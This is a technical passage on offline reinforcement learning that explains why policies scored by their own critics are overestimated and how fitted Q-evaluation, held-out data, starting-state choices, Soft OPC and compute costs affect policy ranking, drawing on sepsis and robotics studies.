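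$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum is the value of the action that the resulting value-based policy π plays, so the equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

FQE solves this equation for π on the same log. The equation has only one solution, because the largest difference between any two solutions would be at most γ times itself and so must be zero. FQE therefore returns the same table as FQI, including every inflated value.

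The two-state problem in the previous section is an example. FQI and FQE both gave 4.5 for action *c* because FQI would choose policy C. If the ten logged rewards for action *x* had happened to average 5.6 instead of 5, both methods would have given 5.04.

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) uses an even smaller example, with one state and two actions whose true mean rewards are both zero. Suppose the logged rewards average 0.15 for the first action and −0.10 for the second. Optimisation picks the first action and values it at 0.15. Re-evaluating that choice on the same log gives 0.15 again, but the expected average on new records of that action is 0.

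*On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the same mistake in algorithms that learn from stored transitions. It proves that estimating a policy's value from the same stored data used to optimise it leads to overestimation. In the worst case, the estimate can be arbitrarily high while the true return is arbitrarily low.

The tabular result depends on full convergence. In the invented task with ten worthless actions, FQE on the same log would give 1.54 to all three candidates, trained for 4, 16 and 32 rounds, because each would play the action with the highest average reward in each state. That value is wrong, but the three policies are equally good, even though FQI's own values for them differed. Re-evaluating on the same log can therefore correct a ranking distorted by different training lengths, but it does not correct the values.

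Candidates can also differ in ways that FQE on the same log would not correct for. For example, they might group patients' measurements into states differently. If FQE used each candidate's own grouping, it would give each converged candidate the same inflated score as its own Q-values.

### What a held-out validation set is for

The remedy is to evaluate the policy on records that were not used to choose it. A lucky run of rewards in the training records would then recur in the new ones only by chance. Tang and Wiens generated 10,000 episodes for training the policies and another 10,000 for scoring them. With real records, a team has to divide one log. It makes sense to keep all of a patient's records in the same part, since they are not independent.

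Mannor and colleagues measured how much it matters to value a policy on different data from the data used to compute it. They used six years of data on 1.72 million customers of a mail-order company, which had to decide whether to send each customer each new catalogue. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. They then computed the best policy from a random part of the data and estimated its value on both that part and the rest.

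When the first part held 1 percent of the data, about 1.6 million records, its estimates were higher than those from the other records by an average of 6.3 percent of the best policy's value. That policy was worth $33.59 per customer, so the bias was about $2.10. The company's historical mailing policy was worth $28.54, so the bias was about 40 percent of the $5.05 that the best policy could add. With 20 percent of the data in the first part, the bias fell to about 1.6 percent of the best policy's value.

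A second sample corrects the estimate, but it does not improve the policy. Mannor and colleagues add that the correction needs the errors in the two samples to be independent. A wrong modelling assumption shared by both produces the same error twice. Neural critics can have this problem with actions that are rare throughout the log. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains a critic to compare 25 treatments and avoids taking the maximum over all of them, because doing so can produce spuriously high values for rarely given treatments. However, only the logged treatments supply regression targets, so the values of the rare ones are still extrapolations. Two critics of the same design may extrapolate in the same way even if they are trained on different patients.

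Holding out data also leaves less for training and gives noisier scores. Mannor and colleagues offer no general rule for the split and suggest choosing it by experiment. Separate validation is also useful when an agent learns by acting rather than from logged data. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for choosing among the policies the agent passes through as it learns.

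Even with held-out data, the top score is usually too high because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, while its true value is at most as high. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best candidate, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. If ten equally good policies had scores with independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner would look about 0.15 better than it is, on average. This bias does not change the ranking, but a team that wants to report the winner's value needs a third set of records to estimate it.

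### Why a second critic can help on the same log

With neural networks, FQI and FQE no longer give exactly the same Q-function, because neural training usually stops before FQI converges and FQE starts from new random weights. If FQI had fully converged and FQE started from its Q-function, with the same data and network, FQE would leave that function unchanged.

The errors of a neural critic come partly from chance patterns in the log and partly from the training run (the initial weights, the batch order and the stopping point). A new critic fitted to the same log repeats much of the error from chance patterns, but its training run produces different errors. The policy tends to choose actions that the old critic overrated. It has no tendency to choose actions that the new critic overrates because of its own initial weights, so that part of the bias disappears.

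Suppose again that ten actions are all worth 0 and that the errors have a variance of 1, half from the log and half from the training run. The old critic gives its highest-rated action an average value of 1.54. A new critic gives that action 0.77 on average if it is trained on the same log, and 0 if it is trained on independent data. For a real network, it is hard to know in advance how much of the error variance comes from the log.

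Algorithms that alternate many times between estimating values and improving the policy have a further problem, which Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) call iterative error exploitation in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They treat the error at each state and action as an extra reward that exists only in the critic. If these errors are the same for every policy, the estimated value is the true value plus the discounted sum of the extra rewards along the policy's path. An algorithm that raises the estimated value therefore also steers the policy towards states and actions with large positive errors. Reusing the same data and starting each critic from the previous one makes the errors persist from one step to the next.

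They illustrate this on a grid with one good state, where the reward is 1, and many bad states whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The log has 100 episodes of 100 steps. A few of the many bad states look good by luck, and repeated improvement on the same log spreads their inflated values to other states. A policy improved only once often does better than one improved repeatedly. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same spreading for actions that rarely appear in the data.

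Brandfonbrener and colleagues also looked for the effect in a simulated two-legged runner. They followed 1,000 state-action pairs through training and ran the current policy three times from each to estimate the true values. The training critic overestimated these values. Critics trained from scratch on independently sampled data did not, although their squared errors tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logged behaviour. The new critics had both different data and different starting weights, so the comparison does not show how well a new critic trained on the original log would have done.

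### The test on 2,560 policies

Paine and colleagues made that comparison on their 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks. Some tasks gave the policy joint positions and velocities directly. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm had to handle objects it could locate only through two cameras, and the reward depended only on success. In the hardest tasks, a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom had to run through a corridor or over gaps, seeing only through a camera that the policy controlled.

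The policies were trained with three algorithms that updated their critics with the same formula, which takes the next action from the current policy, as FQE does. The algorithms differed in how they trained the policy. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the logged actions, and its critic has no influence on the policy. Critic regularized regression (CRR) also imitates logged actions but favours those to which the critic gives high values. Distributed distributional deep deterministic policy gradient (D4PG) trains the policy to choose the actions that maximise the critic's output, with nothing to keep it close to the data. This step does for continuous actions roughly what the maximum does in FQI.

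The settings covered two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and eight training lengths from 50,000 to 225,000 steps, giving 64 combinations. CRR had 128 because it also had two values for a parameter specific to that algorithm.

Each policy then received two scores, the average starting-state value from its training critic and the same average from a new FQE critic. Paine and colleagues compared the scores with the true values from 100 trial episodes per policy. They also tried other ways of turning a critic into a score, which did worse.

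| Algorithm | Policies per task | Overestimation by the training critic | Rank correlation of FQE with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 64 | Least | Above 0.9 on most tasks |
| CRR | 128 | Intermediate | Above 0.9 on most tasks |
| D4PG | 64 | Most | Low on the humanoid tasks |

The training critics overestimated values on all ten tasks and for nearly every policy. On the humanoid tasks, they ranked D4PG's policies highest, though these were actually the worst, so a team relying on that ranking would have tested those first.

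FQE overestimated less than the training critics and had higher rank correlations for every algorithm and every group of tasks. For BC and CRR, picking the five policies with the highest FQE scores usually gave far lower regret than picking a policy of median quality, and the regret was often close to zero. Regret was also often low for D4PG, but FQE still substantially overestimated D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks. On those tasks, the rank correlation stayed low both among D4PG policies and across all 256 policies.

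The mixed ranking suffers because some algorithms overestimate more than others. On the humanoid tasks, the errors don't cancel out between a D4PG policy and a cloned one, because one score is far more inflated than the other. *DT²*, which uses FQE scores to compare pairs of policies, argues that systematic errors tend to cancel out in such comparisons. That is plausible when both policies stay close to the log.

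The study ran FQE on the same data used to train the policies, so errors from the log could carry over from the training critic to the new one. This may explain part of the remaining overestimation for D4PG. But D4PG's policies also choose actions far from the data, which would make them hard to evaluate even on new records. Without a comparison on held-out data, it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

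The training critics also varied in size, learning rate and training length, while FQE gave every policy an equally large critic, with 1,024 units per layer, and the same amount of training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from judging all candidates with equally good networks, which is a good reason to use FQE but is separate from removing the maximum.

### Policies still scored by their own critics

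Some researchers still rank policies by the Q-values they were trained with. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, trained policies for a robot that plays draughts with a person and adjusts its facial display and the difficulty of the game to the player's mood. They had 232 logged steps from five participants, which covered 63 percent of the 162 state-action pairs. They trained six algorithms under 288 settings in all and scored each run by its own critic's average value at the starting states. They cite Paine and colleagues for this score, but Paine and colleagues advised fitting a new critic with FQE first.

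The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no policy can be worth more than 100. Neural fitted Q iteration, which is FQI with a neural network, averaged 29.75 across its settings but reached 323.68 in one of them, well above that limit. Chu and colleagues attribute its instability to the lack of a separate target network. DQN averaged 0.75 and Double DQN 0.39, which is consistent with the overestimation caused by taking the maximum over Q-values.

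They compared the scores with −1.36, the average discounted return in the log, and treated the algorithm whose score was closest as the most accurate. But the robot chose its actions at random while they collected the log, so −1.36 is the value of random behaviour, and a policy that had learned anything useful should be worth more. An estimate close to −1.36 could come from an accurate critic and a policy no better than random, or from a good policy whose value the critic underestimates.

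*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) handles the problem more carefully. Some of its policies are derived directly from a critic and give higher probability to actions the critic values more. It uses the term "evaluator overlap" for scoring such a policy with the critic that produced it. To avoid this overlap, it trains an independent held-out critic for its offline scores and takes its main results from simulator runs.

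## Which starting states should the score average over?

The usual FQE score is the critic's average value over the states in which episodes begin. Tang and Wiens take these from the first states of the *m* logged episodes:

$$\hat v(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_1^{(j)})\,\hat Q^{\pi}(s_1^{(j)},a)$$

The first state of episode *j* is *s*₁^(*j*). For a deterministic policy, the inner sum is the value of the one action the policy takes. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, apply the same formula to intensive-care records.

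The first states in the log are a fair sample of μ₀ because each one arises before the doctors have acted. Every later state depends partly on the doctors' choices.

The formula also needs to use the policy's own actions. In the earlier example with states S and L, policies A and C have identical Q-functions because they differ only in S, which no episode visits twice. If the log contains *a*, *b* and *c* equally often in S, averaging the critic over these logged first actions would give both policies (1 + 1.5 + 4.5)/3 = 2.33, although A is worth 1.0 and C is worth 4.5.

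### What an average over all logged states measures

Some teams instead average the critic over every state in the log, still with the policy's own actions. This estimates how well the policy would do if it took over at a random moment in a logged episode, which is useful to a hospital that plans to switch a system on for everyone already on the ward. If the policy will treat patients from admission, this average measures the wrong thing and can rank policies differently than an average over starting states would.

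In the S and L example, every episode begins in S. The table shows how the scores change when the average gives L some of the weight.

| Policy | Value in S | Value in L | S alone | S 3/4, L 1/4 | S 1/2, L 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 1.75 |
| C | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.625 | 4.75 |

Starting from S alone, the policies rank C, B, A from best to worst. With half the weight on L, they rank C, A, B. If *w* is the weight on S, A scores 5 − 4*w* and B scores 2 − 0.5*w*, so A moves ahead of B whenever *w* is below 6/7, because A gets credit for playing well in L, a state it never reaches.

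The behaviour policy determines the weight. Each logged episode contains S once, and it contains L only if the logged action in S was *c*. If a fraction *p* of episodes took *c*, the share of S among the logged states is 1/(1 + *p*), which drops below 6/7 when *p* exceeds 1/6. A would therefore score above B on a log from doctors who chose at random among the three actions, and below B on a log from doctors who seldom chose *c*, although the two policies are the same in both cases.

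C stays first throughout because it is at least as good as the others in both states. Two policies can swap ranks only if each does better than the other in some states. This is why the choice of states often matters little in practice, and why it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether it has mattered.

### Four scores compared

Paine and colleagues compared four ways of reducing a critic to a score, using both the training critics and the FQE critics.

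| Score | Calculation | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state value | Average value of the policy's actions in the first states | Best |
| All-states average | Average value of the policy's actions in all logged states | Similar, slightly worse |
| Soft OPC | Average value of the logged actions in successful episodes, minus the average over all episodes | Clearly weaker |
| TD error | Average of *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the log | Poor |

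Soft OPC with an FQE critic generally ranked the policies worse than the initial-state value from the training critic did. So on these tasks, a poor choice of score could cancel the benefit of fitting a new critic.

The average TD error did badly because it reflects how well the critic fits the log, and a critic can fit the log equally well for a good policy and a bad one. In the S and L example, each entry in a converged FQE table is the average of its targets, so the average TD error is zero for all three policies.

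The all-states average did nearly as well as the initial-state value, probably because in tasks such as walking, a policy that does well from the start also does well from most other states. The all-states average also uses far more data points. The robot-arm logs held 8,000 episodes of 400 steps, so the initial-state value averages over 8,000 states and the all-states average over about 3.2 million.

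Some benchmarks average over all states instead of only initial states. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) scores each policy by its mean Q-value over states sampled from the dataset, so FQE's weak rankings there are not direct evidence about the initial-state score.

### How Soft OPC works

Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) introduced soft OPC in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* to rank robot grasping policies that act on camera images. It applies to tasks that end in success or failure, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the last step and no discounting. Irpan and colleagues call an action feasible if the best possible policy could still succeed after it and catastrophic otherwise, so a good policy avoids catastrophic actions.

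They prove that a policy's success rate is at least 1 − *T*(ε + *c*). *T* is the number of steps, ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and *c* is the largest chance that bad luck makes the situation hopeless after a feasible action. With 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and no bad luck, the policy succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. Ranking policies by ε would therefore be useful, but the log does not label the catastrophic actions. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible, but a failed episode may contain one mistake among many reasonable actions.

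Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled classification, and there is a standard way around the missing labels. The average Q-value over all logged actions is a mixture of the averages over feasible and catastrophic ones. If *p* is the share of feasible actions, subtracting *p* times the feasible average leaves the part that comes from the catastrophic actions. A good critic should make that part small. Soft OPC is its negative:

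$$\text{SoftOPC}(Q)=p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[Q(s,a)]$$

Irpan and colleagues set *p* to 1, which, taken literally, would mean that no action is catastrophic. They justify this by arguing that ε counts mistakes only in states that a policy reaches through feasible actions, as an expert would. They also weight each transition by 1/*T* so that long episodes do not dominate the averages.

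If a critic's values average 0.85 in successful episodes and 0.55 overall, its Soft OPC score is 0.30. Adding 5 to every value leaves the score unchanged, which helps with critics that overestimate everything by the same amount. But doubling every value doubles the score, even though the policy that picks the highest-valued action stays the same. Irpan and colleagues also describe OPC, a version that counts how many values exceed a threshold chosen separately for each critic. Their preliminary results suggest that it may work better when critics differ in scale.

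Soft OPC worked very well on real grasping. Using 4,000 logged real-world episodes, it ranked 15 models whose true success rates ranged from 17 to 91 percent, with a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the TD error. It did less well in a small artificial task with random outcomes, where the correlation was 0.51 when actions had their intended effects and 0.20 when the environment replaced 80 percent of them with random ones.

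Most other tasks do not end in success or failure, so a team applying Soft OPC to FQE critics on them has to choose a return above which an episode counts as successful. Paine and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the best, but Soft OPC still lost. d3rlpy's example script, which reports Soft OPC next to the initial-state value, sets the threshold at −300 for a pendulum task.

The other change is more serious. Irpan and colleagues scored policies that pick the highest-valued action, so the Q-function determined the policy. An FQE critic estimates the values of a policy that may pick a different action, and Soft OPC does not use the policy's own action in the state it is scoring. In the S and L example, A and C have identical Q-functions, so Soft OPC gives them the same score whatever the log contains.

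Paine and colleagues suggest that Soft OPC's results are also weaker because it uses values along unsuccessful episodes, where a trained policy may behave very differently from the logged behavior and its critic may be poor.

### Logs that do not show where episodes begin

Computing the initial-state score requires knowing which states began an episode, but many datasets store transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) without episode numbers. If the states are detailed enough that no two are alike, a team can find the starts by looking for states that never appear as the next state of another transition. This fails when many patients share the same coarse state. It also fails if someone has deleted rows from the log, because the state after each gap looks like a start.

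Cutting long records into windows causes a similar error. If a team splits a 100-hour hospital stay into five 20-hour windows, the data contain five "first" states, but only one is an admission. Averaging over the window starts is then close to averaging over all logged states, and can reverse policy rankings in the same way. The windows can still be used to fit the critic, since only the final average needs the true starts.

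Truncating the end of an episode does not have this effect. Tang and Wiens cut their simulated episodes at 20 steps, which leaves every first state in place.

With hospital records, someone also has to decide when the episode starts. It could start at hospital admission, arrival in intensive care or the first abnormal measurement, and each choice gives a different group of starting states. The right choice is the moment when the policy would take over in use.

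### Tasks without a beginning or an end

Some policies run indefinitely. HeartSteps is a phone-based programme that decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk, and its reward is the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. In *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019) had data from a 42-day study with 210 decisions per person. They wanted to judge policies for a year-long study with about 2,000 decisions per person.

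They avoid the question of starting states by estimating the average reward per decision over the long run:

$$\eta^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

The stationary distribution *d*^π is the share of time the policy spends in each state over a long run. If the policy can eventually get from any state to any other, η^π is the same for every starting state. The average over a finite run differs from η^π by an amount inversely proportional to the run's length.

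This requires a different calculation from FQE. Without discounting, the equation for the Q-function becomes *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η = E[*r* + *Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*))], and the method has to estimate η together with *Q*. Here *Q* measures only how much better or worse a state and action are than average. The condition on reaching every state also rules out including fixed traits, such as sex or genetics, in the state, since nobody moves from one group to another. Liao and colleagues give an extension that lets the average differ between such groups.

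They chose the long-run average because discounting gives too little weight to the later months, when people may have got used to the suggestions or tired of them. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions ahead has a weight of 0.37, and one 200 decisions ahead, only 40 days in HeartSteps, has a weight of 0.13.

The discount factor can reverse a ranking. The delayed policy from the earlier example, which earns nothing for 20 steps and 10 per step afterwards, beats a steady 1 per step at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8 it loses, with a discounted value of 0.58 against 5, even though it earns ten times as much per step in the long run. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches η^π from every starting state. A team that keeps FQE can therefore make the starting states matter less by raising γ, but FQE then needs many more iterations.

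Another solution is to keep the discount and average the values over a fixed reference distribution, *R*. Ganesaraman and Kosorok (2026) do this for mobile health in *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* and note that *R* can reflect the patients of clinical interest. They model the state values linearly as Φ(*s*)ᵀθ, so the score is νᵀθ, where ν is the average feature vector under *R*. Changing the population therefore only requires recomputing ν.

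Averaging over all logged states uses the behaviour policy's states as *R*. If *R* were the evaluated policy's stationary distribution, the average value would be exactly η^π/(1 − γ), and the ranking would match the long-run ranking at any discount factor. But that distribution differs for each candidate and is not in the log.

### When new patients start in different states

A policy trained on one hospital's records may be used at another, where patients arrive sicker. FQE uses the starting distribution only in the final average, and *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) lists it as a separate input to the algorithm. A team can therefore rescore every candidate policy for the new population without refitting any critic.

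One way to score a policy for a new population is to reweight the logged first states. Each state *s* gets the weight *w* = μ_new(*s*)/μ₀(*s*), the ratio of its frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old one. The score is the weighted average of the policy's estimated values at these states.

Suppose 80 percent of the logged patients arrive with mild illness and 20 percent with severe illness. Policy P is worth 0.9 for mild cases and 0.1 for severe ones, and policy Q is worth 0.7 and 0.5. Averaged over the log, P scores 0.74 and Q scores 0.66. At the new hospital, 40 percent of patients are mild and 60 percent severe, so each mild case gets a weight of 0.5 and each severe case a weight of 3. P now scores 0.42 and Q scores 0.58. The reweighting also makes the average noisier. A log of 100 patients with the original mix has an effective sample size of 50 by the usual formula,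 (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

The team may not need the weights. If it has a sample of the new hospital's patients at admission, it can average the critic over them without knowing their treatments or outcomes. This can work even for patients unlike any who began an episode in the log, as long as logged episodes reach similar states later. In the S and L example, no logged episode begins in L, but FQE can still score a policy for a population that starts there.

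The results are unreliable if the log contains few records like the new starting states. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) gives an error guarantee for linear models that requires the logged data to cover the initial distribution up to a constant *C*_init. For a plain table, *C*_init is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency at the start under the policy to its frequency in the log. The critic's average squared error at the starting states can be up to *C*_init times its average over the log. If severe patients receiving the policy's treatment made up 0.2 percent of the log and 60 percent of the new starts, the ratio would be 300. Reweighting the final average does not fix this, because those records had almost no influence on the regressions.

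It also cannot help if the two populations differ in ways the state does not record. Patients with the same measurements may respond differently to a drug because of an unrecorded illness. The critic's values are then wrong for the new hospital, even in states the log covers well.

### Noise from a small number of starts

Each episode has only one first state, so the number of first states can be small. The datasets of Paine and colleagues ranged from 100 episodes for the simplest task, swinging up a pole on a cart, to 16,000 for the humanoid tasks. If a policy's value varies between starting states with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05. An error of that size could rank policies in the wrong order when their true values differ by a few hundredths.

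Much of this noise cancels when every policy gets the same starting states, because a sample with many severe patients lowers all the scores together. Suppose the values of two policies each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across patients and a correlation of 0.9. With separate samples of 100 starts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.071. With the same 100 starts, it is 0.022. Sharing starts helps less when the policies suit different patients, and it doesn't help when comparing a policy with a fixed target, such as a minimum survival rate.

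This kind of noise is often the smaller part of the error. Bansal and Sharma report FQE confidence intervals only 0.001 to 0.003 wide. For one policy that aimed only at short hospital stays, FQE gave 0.342 with an interval 0.002 wide, while weighted importance sampling gave 0.912 with an interval 0.007 wide. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one is wrong by more than 0.28. A narrow interval around an average over starting states does not mean the critic is accurate.

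An accurate value at the start depends on everything the policy does afterwards. For any critic *Q̂*, the error of the initial-state score is

$$\hat v(\pi)-v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over episodes that begin in μ₀ and follow the policy. All the terms in *Q̂* cancel except the first, which leaves the estimated value minus the true discounted return. The terms in the sum are the critic's Bellman errors, each discounted by how late the policy meets it.

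This sum excludes errors in states that the policy never reaches. If the critic overrates action *x* in L by 0.6, C's score from S rises by 0.54, and the scores of A and B stay the same. If the score were an average with half its weight on L, the same error would also raise A's score by 0.3. The initial-state score is therefore less affected by such errors.

*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) describes the relevant states and actions with an occupation measure, which is how often the policy visits each of them when it starts from the initial distribution. The paper compares this measure with the distribution of the log. Changing the starting states changes the measure. If policy A started its episodes in L, its score would depend on the records of action *x*, which don't affect its score from S.

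## What does it cost to rank many policies?

Nearly all the computation in ranking policies goes into fitting their critics, since averaging the critics over the starting states takes almost no time. Fitting one policy's critic takes *H* regressions on all *N* logged transitions, one per iteration, so *K* candidate policies take *H* × *K* regressions. Tang and Wiens give the complexity of fitting as O(*HNK*), so doubling the iterations, the transitions or the candidates doubles the work.

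The iterations for one policy must run in sequence because each builds on the previous one. Evaluations of different policies do not depend on each other, so a team with 96 processors can evaluate 96 policies in the time it takes to evaluate one. The total amount of computing stays the same.

*K* is often large because, as Lee and colleagues point out, offline reinforcement learning has no standard method for choosing an algorithm's settings.

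The formula leaves out the computation each regression takes. In the sepsis experiment, a network trained for up to 100 passes through the data, stopping early if it went 10 passes without improving on a held-out tenth of the data. The log held 10,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, or up to 200,000 transitions. One pass through the other nine tenths in batches of 64 takes up to about 2,800 updates, so a regression that stopped after 20 passes would take up to about 56,000.

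### Methods that fit their models only once

Weighted importance sampling needs a single model, which predicts the doctors' action from the state. For episodes of equal length, the estimate is

$$\hat v(\pi)=\frac{\sum_j \rho_j G_j}{\sum_j \rho_j},\qquad \rho_j=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^{(j)}\mid s_t^{(j)})}{\hat\pi_b(a_t^{(j)}\mid s_t^{(j)})},$$

where *G_j* is the discounted return of episode *j* and π̂_b is the fitted behaviour model. A new candidate changes only the numerators of the ratios, so the same behaviour model works for all *K* policies.

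If a policy is deterministic, any episode in which the doctors disagreed with it even once gets a weight of zero. To keep more episodes, Tang and Wiens soften the policy so that it takes its preferred action with probability 0.99 and the other seven actions share the remaining 0.01. A disagreement then makes the episode's weight 693 times smaller than if the doctors had agreed at that step, but not zero. The resulting estimate is for the softened policy, which differs slightly from the original.

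A learned environment model takes two regressions, one for the change in the state and one for the reward. Each candidate policy then needs a simulated episode, or rollout, of *H* steps from each of the *m* starting states. With 96 policies, 10,000 starts and 20 steps, that is 19.2 million simulated steps, each requiring a prediction from both regressions. For the same policies, FQE would process up to 384 million transitions if each of its regressions made one pass through the data, and each needs several.

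| Method | Models fitted for *K* policies | With 96 policies and 20 iterations | Further predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 1 | 1 | One per transition, shared by all policies |
| Learned environment model | 2 | 2 | 2*H* per starting state, for each policy |
| FQE | *HK* | 1,920 | One per starting state, for each policy |
| Doubly robust, with FQE | *HK* + 1 | 1,921 | One per transition, for each policy |

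Rollouts lose their advantage in two situations. First, if the policy chooses actions at random and the team wants the exact expected return, it has to follow every possible action sequence, about 10¹⁸ of them for eight actions over 20 steps. Sampling one action per step avoids this but adds noise. Second, some methods, such as doubly robust estimators, need values at every logged state, and each state needs its own rollouts. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reports that simulating trajectories to estimate Q-values took the most computation in its experiments, while the selection algorithms often took almost none. Its code therefore saves the Q-values to files and reuses them.

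### The test on 96 sepsis policies

Tang and Wiens measured the benefit of the extra computing. Their simulated patients can be in 1,440 states, encoded for the networks as 21 binary features. A patient leaves hospital alive only when all vital signs are normal and all treatments have stopped, and dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal. One patient in five has diabetes, which changes how vasopressors act and makes glucose less stable.

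They repeated the whole experiment ten times, each time with new training and validation data. Every FQE critic had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and ran for 20 iterations, with clipped targets. The table shows the average rank correlation between each score and the true values of the 96 policies.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned environment model | 0.66 |
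| Doubly robust (importance weights with FQE) | 0.64 |
| FQI's own values | Below 0.3 |
| TD error (root mean square) | Below 0.3 |

The scores from weighted importance sampling were very noisy and spread over almost the whole range, even for policies with positive true values. They still separated policies with positive true values from those with negative ones, which explains much of the 0.74.

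The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the methods it combines. It uses importance weights to correct the critic's estimates at every step, so noise in the weights affects the score even when the critic is good. In some repetitions, the policy it ranked first fell short of the best one by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. FQE and weighted importance sampling had the lowest regret@1.

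The case for FQE is weaker for a team that can try several policies. All four off-policy methods had close to zero regret for their top five or top ten policies, so a shortlist of five from any of them would have included a nearly optimal policy. FQI's own values and the TD error still had high regret.

#### Changing the horizon, the data and the doctors

FQE's regret stabilized at about ten iterations. In a separate test, where the candidates were the successive policies of a single training run, 20 iterations gave the lowest regret. Tang and Wiens suggest that longer horizons may do worse because the critics' errors build up. The horizon had little effect on the learned model, but its regret was higher throughout. Weighted importance sampling did best when the softened policy left a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01 to the other actions, and did worse with much smaller or larger values.

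More validation episodes generally lowered regret, most clearly for FQE. The behaviour policy mattered less. When the simulated doctors acted almost optimally, taking a random action only one time in ten, the log contained less variety and regret rose slightly. Mixing 5,000 such episodes with 5,000 random ones did little harm to weighted importance sampling, although a single behaviour model had to describe both kinds of doctor.

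Tang and Wiens list several features of the simulator that may not carry over to hospitals: few actions, short episodes, exact measurements with none missing, and a reward only at the end. Their main logs also covered all states and actions well. They tested only methods common in health care, used plain versions of them, and fitted the models on the same validation data they used to compute the scores. Their candidates all came from FQI, which does nothing to keep a policy close to the logged behavior.

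The candidates' wide range in quality probably also helped. A sixth of the policies had trained for a single round, and it is easier to tell these from well-trained policies than to rank a set of good ones. The 0.89 may therefore overstate how well FQE would rank a shortlist.

### Counting the work against training

The 96 FQE runs took 96 × 20 = 1,920 regressions. Training the policies could take far fewer. The 96 policies come from 16 combinations of network size and learning rate, each stopped at six points in training. If each combination is trained once for 32 rounds, with the policy saved at all six points, training takes 16 × 32 = 512 regressions. Training each policy from the beginning would take 1,008.

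If a training run of *T* rounds saves *C* policies and FQE runs for *H* iterations on each, evaluation takes *CH*/*T* times as many regressions as training. Here the ratio is 6 × 20/32 = 3.75. Saving another policy during training takes almost no extra computation, but evaluating it requires another full FQE run.

The ratio of evaluation updates to training updates was larger in the study by Paine and colleagues. At 250,000 updates per critic, evaluating their 256 policies takes up to 64 million updates for each of the ten tasks. Training would have taken 7.2 million updates if each of their 32 combinations of algorithm and network settings had trained once for 225,000 updates and saved its policy at eight points. If we assume, for illustration, that an update takes 5 milliseconds, the evaluation would take up to 3.7 days per task on one processor.

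The number of regressions can be a misleading measure of compute when the networks differ in size. An FQE critic with 21 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and eight outputs has about 30,000 weights, while the largest sepsis candidates, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, have just over a million. If every regression makes the same number of passes over the data and compute is proportional to the number of weights, evaluating six policies from the largest network takes about a ninth as much compute as training it. For the smallest network, with 100 hidden units, evaluation takes about 37 times as much compute as training. Actual running times differ less, because small networks rarely use a modern processor fully.

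The number of training updates per critic also varies widely. The 2026 comparison in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* used 1,000 to 2,500. *DT²* trains for 200 passes over the data, or about 11,800 updates in its larger tasks, with batches of 1,024. The d3rlpy script mentioned earlier uses 100,000. For 100 candidates, the totals would range from 100,000 updates to 25 million at the setting of Paine and colleagues. Tuning FQE's own settings multiplies these totals by the number of configurations tried. For example, trying 24 configurations on the 96 sepsis policies would take 46,080 regressions if each FQE run took 20 iterations.

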